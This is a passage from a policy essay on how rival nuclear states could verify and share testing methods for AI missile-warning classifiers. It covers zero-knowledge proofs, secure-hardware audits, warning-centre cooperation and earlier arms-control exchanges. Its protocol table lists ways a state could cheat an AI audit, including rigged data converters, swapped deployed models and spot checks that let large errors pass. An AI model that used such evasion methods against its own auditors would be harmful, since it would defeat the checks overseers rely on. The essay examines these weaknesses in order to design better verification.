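*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original calculation. At the default settings, a company could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, but a state hiding one dangerous flaw could stay well below that limit. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would cost about 6.6 times as much.

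A proof also can't show that the test was good. If the simulated attacks are unrealistic, Ostria can honestly prove a score that poorly predicts how the system would perform in a real attack. Proofs help even less with a silent trial, because Velmark would have to trust that the inputs came from Ostria's sensors and that Ostria had not left out days when the system performed badly.

### Testing inside secure hardware

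Another option is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for testing language models this way.

The secure environment starts from a public software image, and the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded. The model's owner checks this statement and then sends in the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test. The environment runs the test and releases only an overall result, without showing either side what the other sent in. It also signs a second statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test.

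Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks on a compressed language model with 8 billion weights. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the difference came from running the compressed model on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

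For rivals, the choice of manufacturer is a bigger problem than cost, because the manufacturer's key signs the statements. If an Ostrian company made the hardware, Velmark would suspect that Ostria could forge a score. If a Velmark company made it, Ostria would fear a hidden way to copy the classifier. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. That makes a forged score harder to pass off as real, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the classifier.

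### Neutral tests and stand-in models

If Ostria knows the test launches in advance, it can tune its classifier to them. A university in a third country could write the test and keep it secret until Ostria has deposited its fingerprints. Each set of launches would work only once, since engineers could train on it afterwards.

The format of the data is harder to settle. Ostria's classifier is built for data from Ostria's own sensors, with their particular wavelengths, blur and noise. If Ostria told the university enough to imitate those sensors, it would reveal the details it most wants to protect. The university could instead describe each launch by its path and brightness, and let Ostria convert the description into sensor data with secret software. But Ostria could write a converter that made every attack unnaturally easy to recognise. The classifier would then pass the test but might still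 fail on real sensor data.

A joint test on a stand-in, such as the exercise with an invented missile, avoids this problem. It is good evidence of how well Ostria's engineers test, but it gives no direct evidence about the classifier Ostria actually uses.

### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but a full radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design. An instrument called an information barrier takes the measurement inside a sealed box, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a yes or no, often as a green or red light.

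Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used a simpler kind of limited measurement. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on full information barriers from 1996 to 2002. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos measured a classified plutonium weapon component in front of Russian visitors. The display showed only whether the component met each of six criteria, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed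 host, and a cobalt source was used in place of plutonium.

These trials showed that engineers can build such an instrument, but building one that both sides trust proved harder. The host must be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show a pass. Inspectors can't take it apart after use, because it may still hold secret data.

A partial answer is to build ten identical instruments. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and dismantle the other nine. A host that rigged a single instrument would have a one in ten chance of escaping detection, assuming the inspectors could recognise the rigging.

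Several of these ideas carry over to software. A proof that a classifier scored "at least 98 per cent" also gives only a yes or no answer, and random selection works for test launches too. Software has an advantage because a fingerprint identifies an exact file, while a radiation reading identifies only a type of object.

Other parts don't carry over to AI. Plutonium gives off radiation that physicists on both sides can measure and agree about. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable physical measurement of AI would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. A warhead can also be in only one place, but a state can copy software in seconds and show inspectors one version while using another.

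### A protocol between Ostria and Velmark

Suppose Ostria wants to prove to Velmark each year that its classifier is right about at least 98 per cent of 3,000 simulated launches. A university in a third country writes the simulator. The table lists the steps and the ways each state could cheat.

| Step | How Ostria could cheat | How Velmark could cheat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ostria deposits fingerprints of its classifier, alarm threshold, converter and test plan. | Deposit many classifiers and report only the best | Guess the contents of short files | One deposit a year, with a random number added to each file |
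| 2. The states pick the launches at random from an agreed mix. | Withdraw if the launches look hard | Press for a mix that probes one suspected weakness | Count withdrawal as a failure, and let the university set the mix |
| 3. Ostria converts the launches and runs the classifier. | Use a converter that makes attacks too easy to recognise | No obvious way | None that keeps the sensors secret |
| 4. Ostria sends a zero-knowledge proof that it reached 98 per cent. | Use a whole-number version that differs from the real classifier | Claim that a valid proof failed | Use the whole-number version in service, and let the university check the proof too |
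| 5. Ostria installs the classifier in its warning centre. | Install a different one | Demand access in order to spy | None that both states would accept |

To make the random choice, each state picks a secret number and sends the other state the number's fingerprint. Both then reveal their numbers, and the simulator uses the sum, cutting off any digits beyond an agreed length. Neither state can control the sum, because each had to fix its own number before seeing the other's.

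Even yes or no answers can reveal a lot if Velmark gets enough of them. Suppose Velmark wants to know how dim a missile must be before Ostria's classifier misses it more than half the time, and there are 1,000 possible levels of brightness. If each test used missiles of a single brightness, Velmark could halve the remaining range with each answer, so ten answers would be enough (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). This is why the protocol allows only one answer a year, about a fixed mix of launches.

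The first two steps and the proof itself are fairly secure. The converter is a serious weakness, although Ostria would have to deliberately deceive Velmark to exploit it. The last step is weaker still, because Ostria could break its word there without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Is the tested classifier the one in use?

Ostria may have good reasons to change its software after the test. Engineers might find and repair a fault, or retrain the classifier for a new satellite. In a crisis, commanders might lower the alarm threshold because they fear missing an attack. Any of these changes would outdate the test result, and Velmark would care most about the lower threshold. But a promise never to change tested software would be dangerous, because it would leave known faults in place.

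Velmark would need to look inside the warning centre to know which classifier was running. Ostria would not admit Velmark's inspectors, because they might learn where the sensor data arrives, how crews respond and which cables to cut. A monitoring device connected to the computers would be no better, since it could give Velmark a way to interfere with them.

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases and inspected each other's weapons there, mostly with simple measurements. Satellites helped because missiles are large and slow to move, but they cannot detect whether a technician has loaded a different file onto an AI system.

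Baker also describes how inspectors checking that countries were not building nuclear weapons concentrated at first on facilities those countries had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Velmark could likewise check a declared classifier perfectly and never learn about an undeclared one.

Secure hardware could help a state prove a little more without showing its system. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and that model's score. Ostria could collect similar statements for its classifier's outputs and release some of them a year later. Velmark could ask for the statements from a day when it launched a test missile, because it would know what Ostria's sensors should have detected.

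But Ostria could produce those statements on a separate computer while its commanders relied on different software. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit because, as Song explains, they show that a company has a valid calculation but not which machine performed it. Velmark can therefore get good evidence that a tested classifier exists without knowing whether anyone in the warning centre uses it.

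### How much of an exchange needs proof?

Much of what Ostria and Velmark would exchange is useful without any proof. Suppose Ostria recommends that the training and test simulators rely on different intelligence. Velmark can apply this to its own classifier and see whether the new test reveals mistakes that the old one missed. The advice is just as good if Ostria doesn't follow it. Ostria could deliberately recommend a bad method, but Velmark can try a method on its own recordings before adopting it.

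Velmark needs proof when it would take a risk based on Ostria's reports. For example, it might hold larger missile exercises during a crisis because it believes that Ostria's classifier rarely gives false alarms. If that belief is wrong, the exercises could set off a false alarm. No available method justifies that much trust, so Velmark should plan its exercises as if Ostria's classifier might fail.

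Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. Fingerprints suit such measures because they cost almost nothing and reveal almost nothing until a state chooses to disclose the file.

Deposited fingerprints would be most useful after an accident. Suppose Ostria's classifier mistakes a Velmark space launch for an attack, and Ostria explains that its testers had identified this type of error and were working on a repair. Velmark would have little reason to believe this, since Ostria could have invented the explanation after the accident. But if Ostria had deposited the fingerprint of its test report six months earlier, it could now hand over the relevant pages, and Velmark could check that they were at least six months old. Ostria would need to fingerprint each page separately so that it could reveal one without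 the rest. It would also need to number the pages so that it could not deposit several contradictory versions and reveal only the convenient one.

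## What did earlier exchanges between nuclear rivals achieve?

Nuclear rivals have exchanged ideas about safety devices, reports of missile launches and recordings of underground explosions, but the public record shows no exchange of methods for testing warning software. Some of these exchanges have lasted for decades, while other planned exchanges fell through before they began.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

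A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from a higher command. On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those with allied forces (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*).

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could hit the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan, partly for a Soviet audience. The United States disclosed the purpose of the locks and the principle behind them, but kept the designs and codes secret. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, although it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed.

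In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war, each side also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against unauthorised use as it saw fit, but neither had to describe them. A state that published its rules for testing AI would be doing something similar to what McNaughton did, since its rival would learn what to aim for but would have to work out the details itself.

China asked for direct help with the locks in 1982, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited its nuclear test site. The Department of Energy refused, arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts this in a history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) and says Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

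The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help non-nuclear states build them, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The refusal also may not have kept the technology from China. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with the locks.

The law was a bigger obstacle with Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials debated whether to offer Pakistan the locks and decided against it. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent almost $100 million on training and equipment to protect Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. A state that accepted test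 software from a rival would have the same worry.

### Ding on tacit knowledge

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain why the United States helped some countries make their nuclear weapons safer and not others. It compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. The United States wanted the other country's weapons to be safe in every case, so that motive alone doesn't explain the different decisions. Much depended on how complicated the technology was.

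The early locks were fairly simple, so a speech could convey the main idea. Later ones were built deep into the warhead. To help another country install one, American engineers would have needed to discuss how that country's warhead worked and might have revealed something about their own.

Complicated technology also depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Engineers usually pass it on by working together for months or years. Between rival countries, this gives each side many chances to spy on the other, so governments are unlikely to allow it unless the scientists have already built some trust. In Ding's account, American and Russian weapons scientists had that trust in the 1990s, which made deeper cooperation possible.

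Testing AI involves both kinds of knowledge. A state can write down the rule that every retrained classifier needs a full retest, and a rival can copy it the same day. It is much harder to write down how an experienced engineer recognises that a simulated plume looks wrong. If Ding is right, rivals could exchange forms and definitions with little preparation, but would need years of contact before they could teach each other to validate a simulator.

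RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the locks. It suggests that the United States avoid technical cooperation with China on AI, which could improve Chinese capabilities, and concentrate on risk management procedures or incident reports. It also argues that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. These two pieces of advice conflict, because experts who discuss only procedures will not learn much about each other's technical work.

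### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Hecker's history includes a case in which experts built up contact and then lost it. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues from Los Alamos spent a week with Chinese weapons scientists in Mianyang and Beijing. Both sides gave talks about their work, and Hecker thought the Chinese revealed far more about their programme than they had ever told the United States before. The Americans had concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe and had not designed them to withstand accidents.

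Hecker wanted to cooperate on four subjects, including the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw it. A Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the contacts had warned Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". As the government's role grew, the Los Alamos scientists lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

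The narrower programme still produced a useful demonstration in June 1998, when American and Chinese specialists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material. Like a joint test on an invented missile, the demonstration showed a method without involving either country's weapons.

In January 1999, a committee of the US House of Representatives completed a report that accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The laboratory exchanges ended in the uproar that followed. Hecker had hoped that success with nuclear materials would lead to work on weapon safety, but the programme never reached that stage.

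Later cooperation on civilian nuclear security has also suffered. The two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) writes that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, so unofficial contacts have outlasted official ones.

### The joint watch at the turn of 2000

Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. American and Russian officials thought their missiles were safe, but they worried that a faulty warning computer might falsely report an attack. They set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, where officers from both countries could check any alarm together.

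Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data. Russia withdrew from the plan in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and returned only after considerable American pressure, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The two countries' defence ministers signed a new agreement on 13 September. The Arms Control Association reported that the centre finished its own testing in late November, with only weeks to spare.

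The joint watch began on 30 December and was due to run until 15 January. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two interpreters. For any launch with a range of at least 500 kilometres, they were to share seven facts:

- the time of the launch
- its location
- its direction
- the expected time of impact
- the expected place of impact
- the type of rocket
- whether there was one missile or several

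Nearly all the data came from the American side. Russia would not supply electronic data from its sensors, although its officers could pass on information by telephone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). Some analysts thought Russia did not want to reveal how far its network had decayed. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *False alarm, nuclear danger* (March 2000) gave this view some support, describing Russia's warning radars and satellites as breaking down. Russia had also dropped an earlier plan to host American officers in Moscow.

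No false alarm occurred. The crews saw three short-range missiles that Russian forces fired into Chechnya, but their range was below the 500-kilometre limit. The centre therefore showed that the two militaries could staff a joint watch at short notice, but not whether the officers would have believed one another during a real alarm.

The officers exchanged the output of a warning system, and nobody had to explain how that system worked or how its makers had tested it. But the crews did work together to test a prototype website on which each country could announce its launches in advance, and they gave the developers feedback. Rivals can apparently cooperate on testing software when it is new, shared and contains no secrets.

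### The centre that never opened

The temporary centre was meant to lead to a permanent one in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement on 4 June 2000 (White House, *Memorandum of Agreement*, 2000). American and Russian officers would have worked there around the clock, exchanging the same seven facts about each launch, if possible almost as soon as their sensors detected it.

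Under the agreement, each side would protect its sensors by sending processed information without specifying which satellite or radar it came from. The exchange would start with launches of long-range missiles and space rockets, then expand to shorter-range missiles and later to some launches by other countries.

Parts of the text come close to an agreement on testing. For up to 100 days before the centre started work, the two sides would test its procedures, equipment and software together and correct any faults. They also had to agree on how to certify the hardware and software. These rules covered only the system for exchanging data, so neither side would have seen how the other tested its warning software. But they are a precedent for two nuclear rivals jointly deciding whether software is ready.

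The centre was due to open in a former kindergarten about a year after the signing, but it never opened. The 2000 agreement had not settled whether the United States would pay Russian taxes on its equipment or who would be liable for any damage, and it prohibited construction until the liability question was settled. The two governments argued about both questions for years.

In 2001 a fire cut Russia's contact with its warning satellites. According to Arms Control Today's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System*, accounts of how long the interruption lasted ranged from less than a day to four days. The joint centre could have given Russia a second source of information during that time, but the tax and liability dispute was still delaying it.

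In late 2006 the two governments settled a similar liability dispute over another project, which raised hopes for the centre. By then, however, a US plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland had created a larger problem. In April 2007 two Russian officials said that Moscow would not want to reveal sensitive details of its warning system to a country with such plans, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. The United States later offered to share warning data at centres in Moscow or near Brussels, according to a chronology by the National Academies, but that offer was part of the same argument about missile defence. Talks continued under President Barack Obama and ended after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

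The Moscow centre was probably held up less by legal disputes than by the lack of a deadline like the one the year 2000 set for the Colorado centre. Governments that badly want a project can usually resolve a tax dispute, and the United States and Russia had opened the Colorado centre within three months of signing the agreement for it. The delay then left the Moscow project exposed to each new quarrel between them.

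### Advance notice of launches

Launch notices have a much better record. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. An agreement of 31 May 1988 extended this to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each side sends the planned date, launch area and expected landing area at least 24 hours ahead.

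The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that exchange messages between the two governments. The American center began work on 1 April 1988, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption to the 1988 agreement since it took effect. Russia said it was still sending notices after it suspended the New START treaty in February 2023. In November 2024, it warned the United States before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine, which reduced the chance that American officers would mistake the missile's target.

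Other countries have made similar agreements, with gaps that differ from one to the next.

| Agreement | What states announce | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union (now Russia), 1988 | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Shorter-range missiles |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches, with the general type of rocket, launch area, direction and time window | Voluntary, with no cruise missiles and several important states missing |
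| India and Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, at least 72 hours before a five-day window | Cruise missiles and launches from submerged submarines |
| Russia and China, 2009 | Ballistic missile and space launches | Missiles below a range limit |
| United States and China | No standing agreement | All launches |

The Hague Code is the widest of these arrangements, with apparently 145 member states. Alberque and colleagues give that figure in one passage and 154 in another. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran, Egypt and Syria have not joined. Members have not always complied. Russia stopped sending notices under the Code in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010. The notices are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are now.

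The gap for cruise missiles in India and Pakistan's notice agreement mattered on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. Nobody can give advance notice of an accident, but India also failed to use its hotlines with Pakistan afterwards and acknowledged the launch only two days later.

China has resisted a standing notification agreement with the United States, citing the secrecy of its operations and the risk of spying. With advance notice, a rival would know when to point its sensors at a test range, but Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) argue in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* that this would add little, because each state already has or is building the means to watch such tests. They propose an agreement between China, Russia and the United States that would also cover gliding missiles, which no state had then promised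 to announce. China did notify the United States and some other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, but it could decide differently next time.

States that exchange launch notices give each other data that warning officers need. The notices contain no information about how a state tests its software, but they could also help the engineers who test it.

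### Using notices to label real launches

Suppose Velmark announces that it will launch a space rocket from its northern range between 3 and 6 May, and Ostria's satellites record a hot plume there on 4 May. Ostria's engineers can use the notice to label the recording "space launch" without guessing from the flight path. If Ostria's AI classifier had classified the plume as a missile attack, they would know it was wrong.

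If Ostria receives 30 such notices a year, it will have 300 labelled launches after ten years. By the 3/*n* rule, a classifier that raised no false alarms on them would probably have a false alarm rate below 1 per cent on launches of that kind.

Existing notices are not ideal for this purpose. The 1988 agreement lets a country give a four-day launch window instead of an exact time. If Velmark launched a space rocket and a missile from the same range in the same window, Ostria might confuse them. A report after the launch would help. In December 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to send such reports within 48 hours, but they never put the agreement into practice.

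The seven facts planned for the Moscow centre would have made better labels. They would have given the launch time to the minute and the position to one minute of latitude (just under two kilometres). However, they would have come from the two sides' sensors and could have been wrong. The launching country knows exactly what it launched, so its own report is the better source for the rocket's type.

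As with the labels on simulated records, engineers would have to keep the notice out of the classifier's input. Otherwise a rival could hide an attack behind an announcement. Engineers should also record the classifier's answer before they look up the notice, so that it cannot influence how they read a doubtful result.

Notices can't fill the largest gap in the data, because nobody will announce a surprise attack with hundreds of missiles. But under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share more detailed data. Each side would give the other the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights, including acceleration and the performance of each stage. The treaty also restricted encryption of these signals. The purpose was to verify limits on missiles, but the same kind of data would let engineers check a simulated flight of a rival's missile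 against a real one.

START expired on 5 December 2009. New START, which has also expired, allowed a much narrower exchange of missile test data, covering no more than five launches a year. The United States and Russia have already shared data more revealing than most of what experts propose sharing for AI, although they did so under a treaty with inspections.

### Shared data on nuclear tests

Monitoring for nuclear explosions is the closest precedent for rivals testing warning software on common data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because some of the required states have not ratified it, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide monitoring network. About nine in ten of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are running. The network records vibrations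 in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity.

Scientists began preparing for this in 1976, when an international disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of seismic experts that included Americans and Soviets. The group ran large trial exchanges of data in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. By the time diplomats finished the treaty, the experts had spent almost twenty years agreeing on formats and finding out what went wrong when dozens of countries sent data to one place.

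Member states receive both the raw recordings and the organisation's analysis. Software first combines signals from different stations into a list of probable events. Human analysts then remove false events and add missed ones. Anyone with access can use the corrected list as labels for testing a new program.

Arora, Russell and Sudderth did this in *NET-VISA* (2013). Their program estimates which set of events would best explain all the signals, and accounts for stations that should have detected an event but did not. On the organisation's data, it missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software then in use. It also found some events that the analysts had overlooked, which shows that the labels contain mistakes. The organisation later began using the program in its operations to suggest extra events to its analysts.

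National data centres also hold exercises in which they all analyse the same suspicious event and compare their conclusions. Some events have been fictional, with simulated radioactive traces, much like the invented missile in the exercise suggested for Ostria and Velmark.

States still withhold a good deal of information. The United States, for example, has its own network for detecting nuclear tests and does not share all of its data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so states can agree about the data without having to agree on an accusation.

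The exchange has survived serious political trouble. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in November 2023 but said it would keep its stations running. Countries also use the data for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons to keep the network going. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty and are outside the exchange.

The Vienna network has two advantages that missile warning lacks. Its stations were built for sharing, so their sensitivity is not a military secret, and real examples exist of the events its software looks for. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and the network detected all six of North Korea's between 2006 and 2017. For missile warning, two rivals could share civilian sensor recordings of announced space launches, which would let them compare false alarms but not missed detections.

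### What the lasting exchanges had in common

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements on launch notices have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed. The other cases mostly fit this pattern. A launch notice is a short message about a fact the sender already knows, whereas the Moscow centre needed a building, 35 officers, a tax agreement and a continuous supply of data from secret sensors.

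Keeping an exchange apart from larger disputes also helped. In May 1988 the negotiators took launch notices out of the START talks and finished a separate agreement within weeks, three years before START. The Moscow centre became tied to the dispute over missile defence and failed. The exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories had no such separation when the spying accusations came. The war in Yugoslavia nearly stopped the Colorado centre too.

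Routine also matters, because staff who exchange messages every week learn what a normal message looks like and notice when one is missing. The seismic experts had trial runs, and the risk reduction centres have permanent staff. Kennedy's officials managed without either, but they were only passing on an idea.

States were more secretive when their systems were weak. Russia seems to have withheld its warning data partly because its network was in poor condition, even though a second source of data would have helped it most then. A state whose AI had done badly in tests might refuse to discuss testing for the same reason. It would find it easier to join an exchange that began with general procedures than one that began with test results.

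These patterns come from a handful of cases that are not independent. The United States took part in most of them, and the Colorado and Moscow centres were two stages of one project. The exchanges that lasted were each narrow, cheap and separate from other disputes, so nobody can tell which quality mattered most. The fact that an exchange lasted also does not prove that it prevented a war.

If the patterns hold, the United States and Russia could send each other a yearly document on testing through their existing risk reduction centres, without new buildings or staff. The United States and China have no such centres and would have to use the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026, which has no routine yet.

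## Would sharing make nuclear war less likely?

There is no public record of nuclear rivals exchanging methods for testing warning software, so nobody can measure whether an exchange would make war less likely. The arguments are about incentives and how people respond to machines, and the evidence on both is indirect.

### The case for sharing

A false alarm in Ostria could kill people in Velmark, but Ostria alone decides how much testing to pay for. Suppose another round of tests would cost Ostria 10 units and reduce the expected harm to each state by 8 units. Ostria would not spend 10 units to avoid 8 units of harm to itself, even though the two states together would avoid 16. If Velmark shares a method that cuts the cost to 6 units, running the tests is in Ostria's own interest.

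This argument is probably weaker for nuclear warning than for most shared dangers. A mistaken launch would bring retaliation, so Ostria already has a very strong reason to avoid one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to the US military adopting it. Sharing would therefore help most where a state wants to test properly but doesn't know how.

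Sharing might also slow a race between militaries to adopt AI. According to CNAS's 2021 paper, fear of a rival can lead militaries to cut testing short, and this pressure is usually highest just before and during wars. The same pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as already racing to bring AI into nuclear command, although there is little public evidence that such systems are in service.

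Secrecy probably makes the fear worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop where 30 specialists warned that states may assume the worst about a rival's AI, for example that it can launch missiles automatically after a warning. If Velmark knew that Ostria's software had to pass a year-long silent trial, it would have less reason to expect a sudden deployment. But news that Ostria had finished the trial could make Velmark hurry.

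Test methods may also have little influence on the race. Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). A state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may want fast, automated warning even if it knows testing is incomplete.

Common terms would be useful in a crisis, when a government may have no time to work out what a rival means by "validated". American and Chinese experts cited by AsiaOne warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. In the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, participants used the same words differently. AI researchers used "explainability" to mean a technical method built into a model, while policymakers often meant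 an expert's ability to tell them how the model had reached its answer.

### Objections and replies

Better testing could improve a rival's forces. Horowitz warns that even informal agreements might help adversaries make their AI more reliable and so more effective, and expects the United States to be especially cautious about China. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, reply that states can separate the work of showing that a system behaves correctly (assurance) from the work that makes it powerful. AI companies, for example, readily publish safety research but guard their model designs and training data. Wallin and Reddie add that assurance techniques carry over between uses, such as from medical devices to intelligence analysis.

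But if techniques carry over so easily, a rival could also use them to improve software that hunts for missile submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives such software as an example of AI that could tempt a state to strike first. This objection is much weaker for warning systems, because better warning in Velmark would hurt Ostria mainly if Ostria were planning a surprise attack. Horowitz suggests looking for a modern equivalent of permissive action links, one that would make AI safer without making it more capable, but admits it is unclear how this could work technically.

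An exchange could also make AI in nuclear command seem acceptable, which should worry people who want a ban. Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026) reports that a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome in July 2026 called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The paper responds that a treaty would take time, and that confidence-building measures could meanwhile establish the practices it might rest on.

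The word "reckless" implies that some uses are not reckless, and states could hardly tell which without discussing tests. An exchange might strengthen the case against AI, since a state that had to explain how it validated its simulation of a mass attack might have to admit that it couldn't validate it. A defence ministry might still present a rival's participation as approval of its system. The two governments could make this less likely by stating in the agreement that describing a test does not endorse the system.

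Good test results could also create false confidence, as in Saltini's fictional crisis of 2029. Shanahan and Lin share this worry about AI in nuclear command generally. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the test scenario for a real attack. But software that got its data directly from the satellites and radars might have exposed the error.

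The most serious objection to sharing is that it could increase trust in the software enough to outweigh the benefit of making the software better. The best reply is to share failures and untested conditions instead of scores. Horowitz recommends training people in the strengths and limits of algorithms so that their trust matches the software's real performance, and a list of failures would help with that. However, a minister may well remember 3,000 successful tests and forget the paragraph about missing data.

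States may also lie about their tests. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules that the liar can be accused of breaking. An exchange could provide some of those rules. As with Ostria and Velmark, a lie would matter mainly if it led the recipient to relax its own precautions.

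The final objection is that one side would disclose more than the other. Wallin and Reddie acknowledge the temptation to expect one-sided sharing by the United States, but answer that Chinese researchers have published enough on AI safety for American developers to learn from. They leave open how far Chinese military AI follows that research. Even if the United States learned nothing in return, it would benefit from fewer Chinese false alarms.

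This reply is less convincing for states with vulnerable nuclear forces. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than states with secure forces. States with vulnerable forces would also have more to lose by revealing a weakness, so they may be the least willing to describe their testing, even though it matters most.

### Would a moratorium rule out sharing?

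In a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini proposed a moratorium on putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems. All nine nuclear-armed states would ideally join, but the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises could start the discussions. The moratorium would last until states had a robust set of criteria for using neural networks, or until the networks became much more reliable and easier to interpret.

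As a precedent, Saltini cites the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which encouraged the use of computer simulation and helped bring about US support for the test-ban treaty. The comparison is weakened by the fact that no instrument can detect a neural network inside a distant warning centre the way seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion. Saltini also hoped that states would discuss the risks before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, but that conference ended without agreement on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

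States could share their testing practices during the moratorium while keeping the software out of service. Saltini wants the pause to make room for talks on methods of control and verification, and states could hardly agree on criteria for ending it without comparing how they test.

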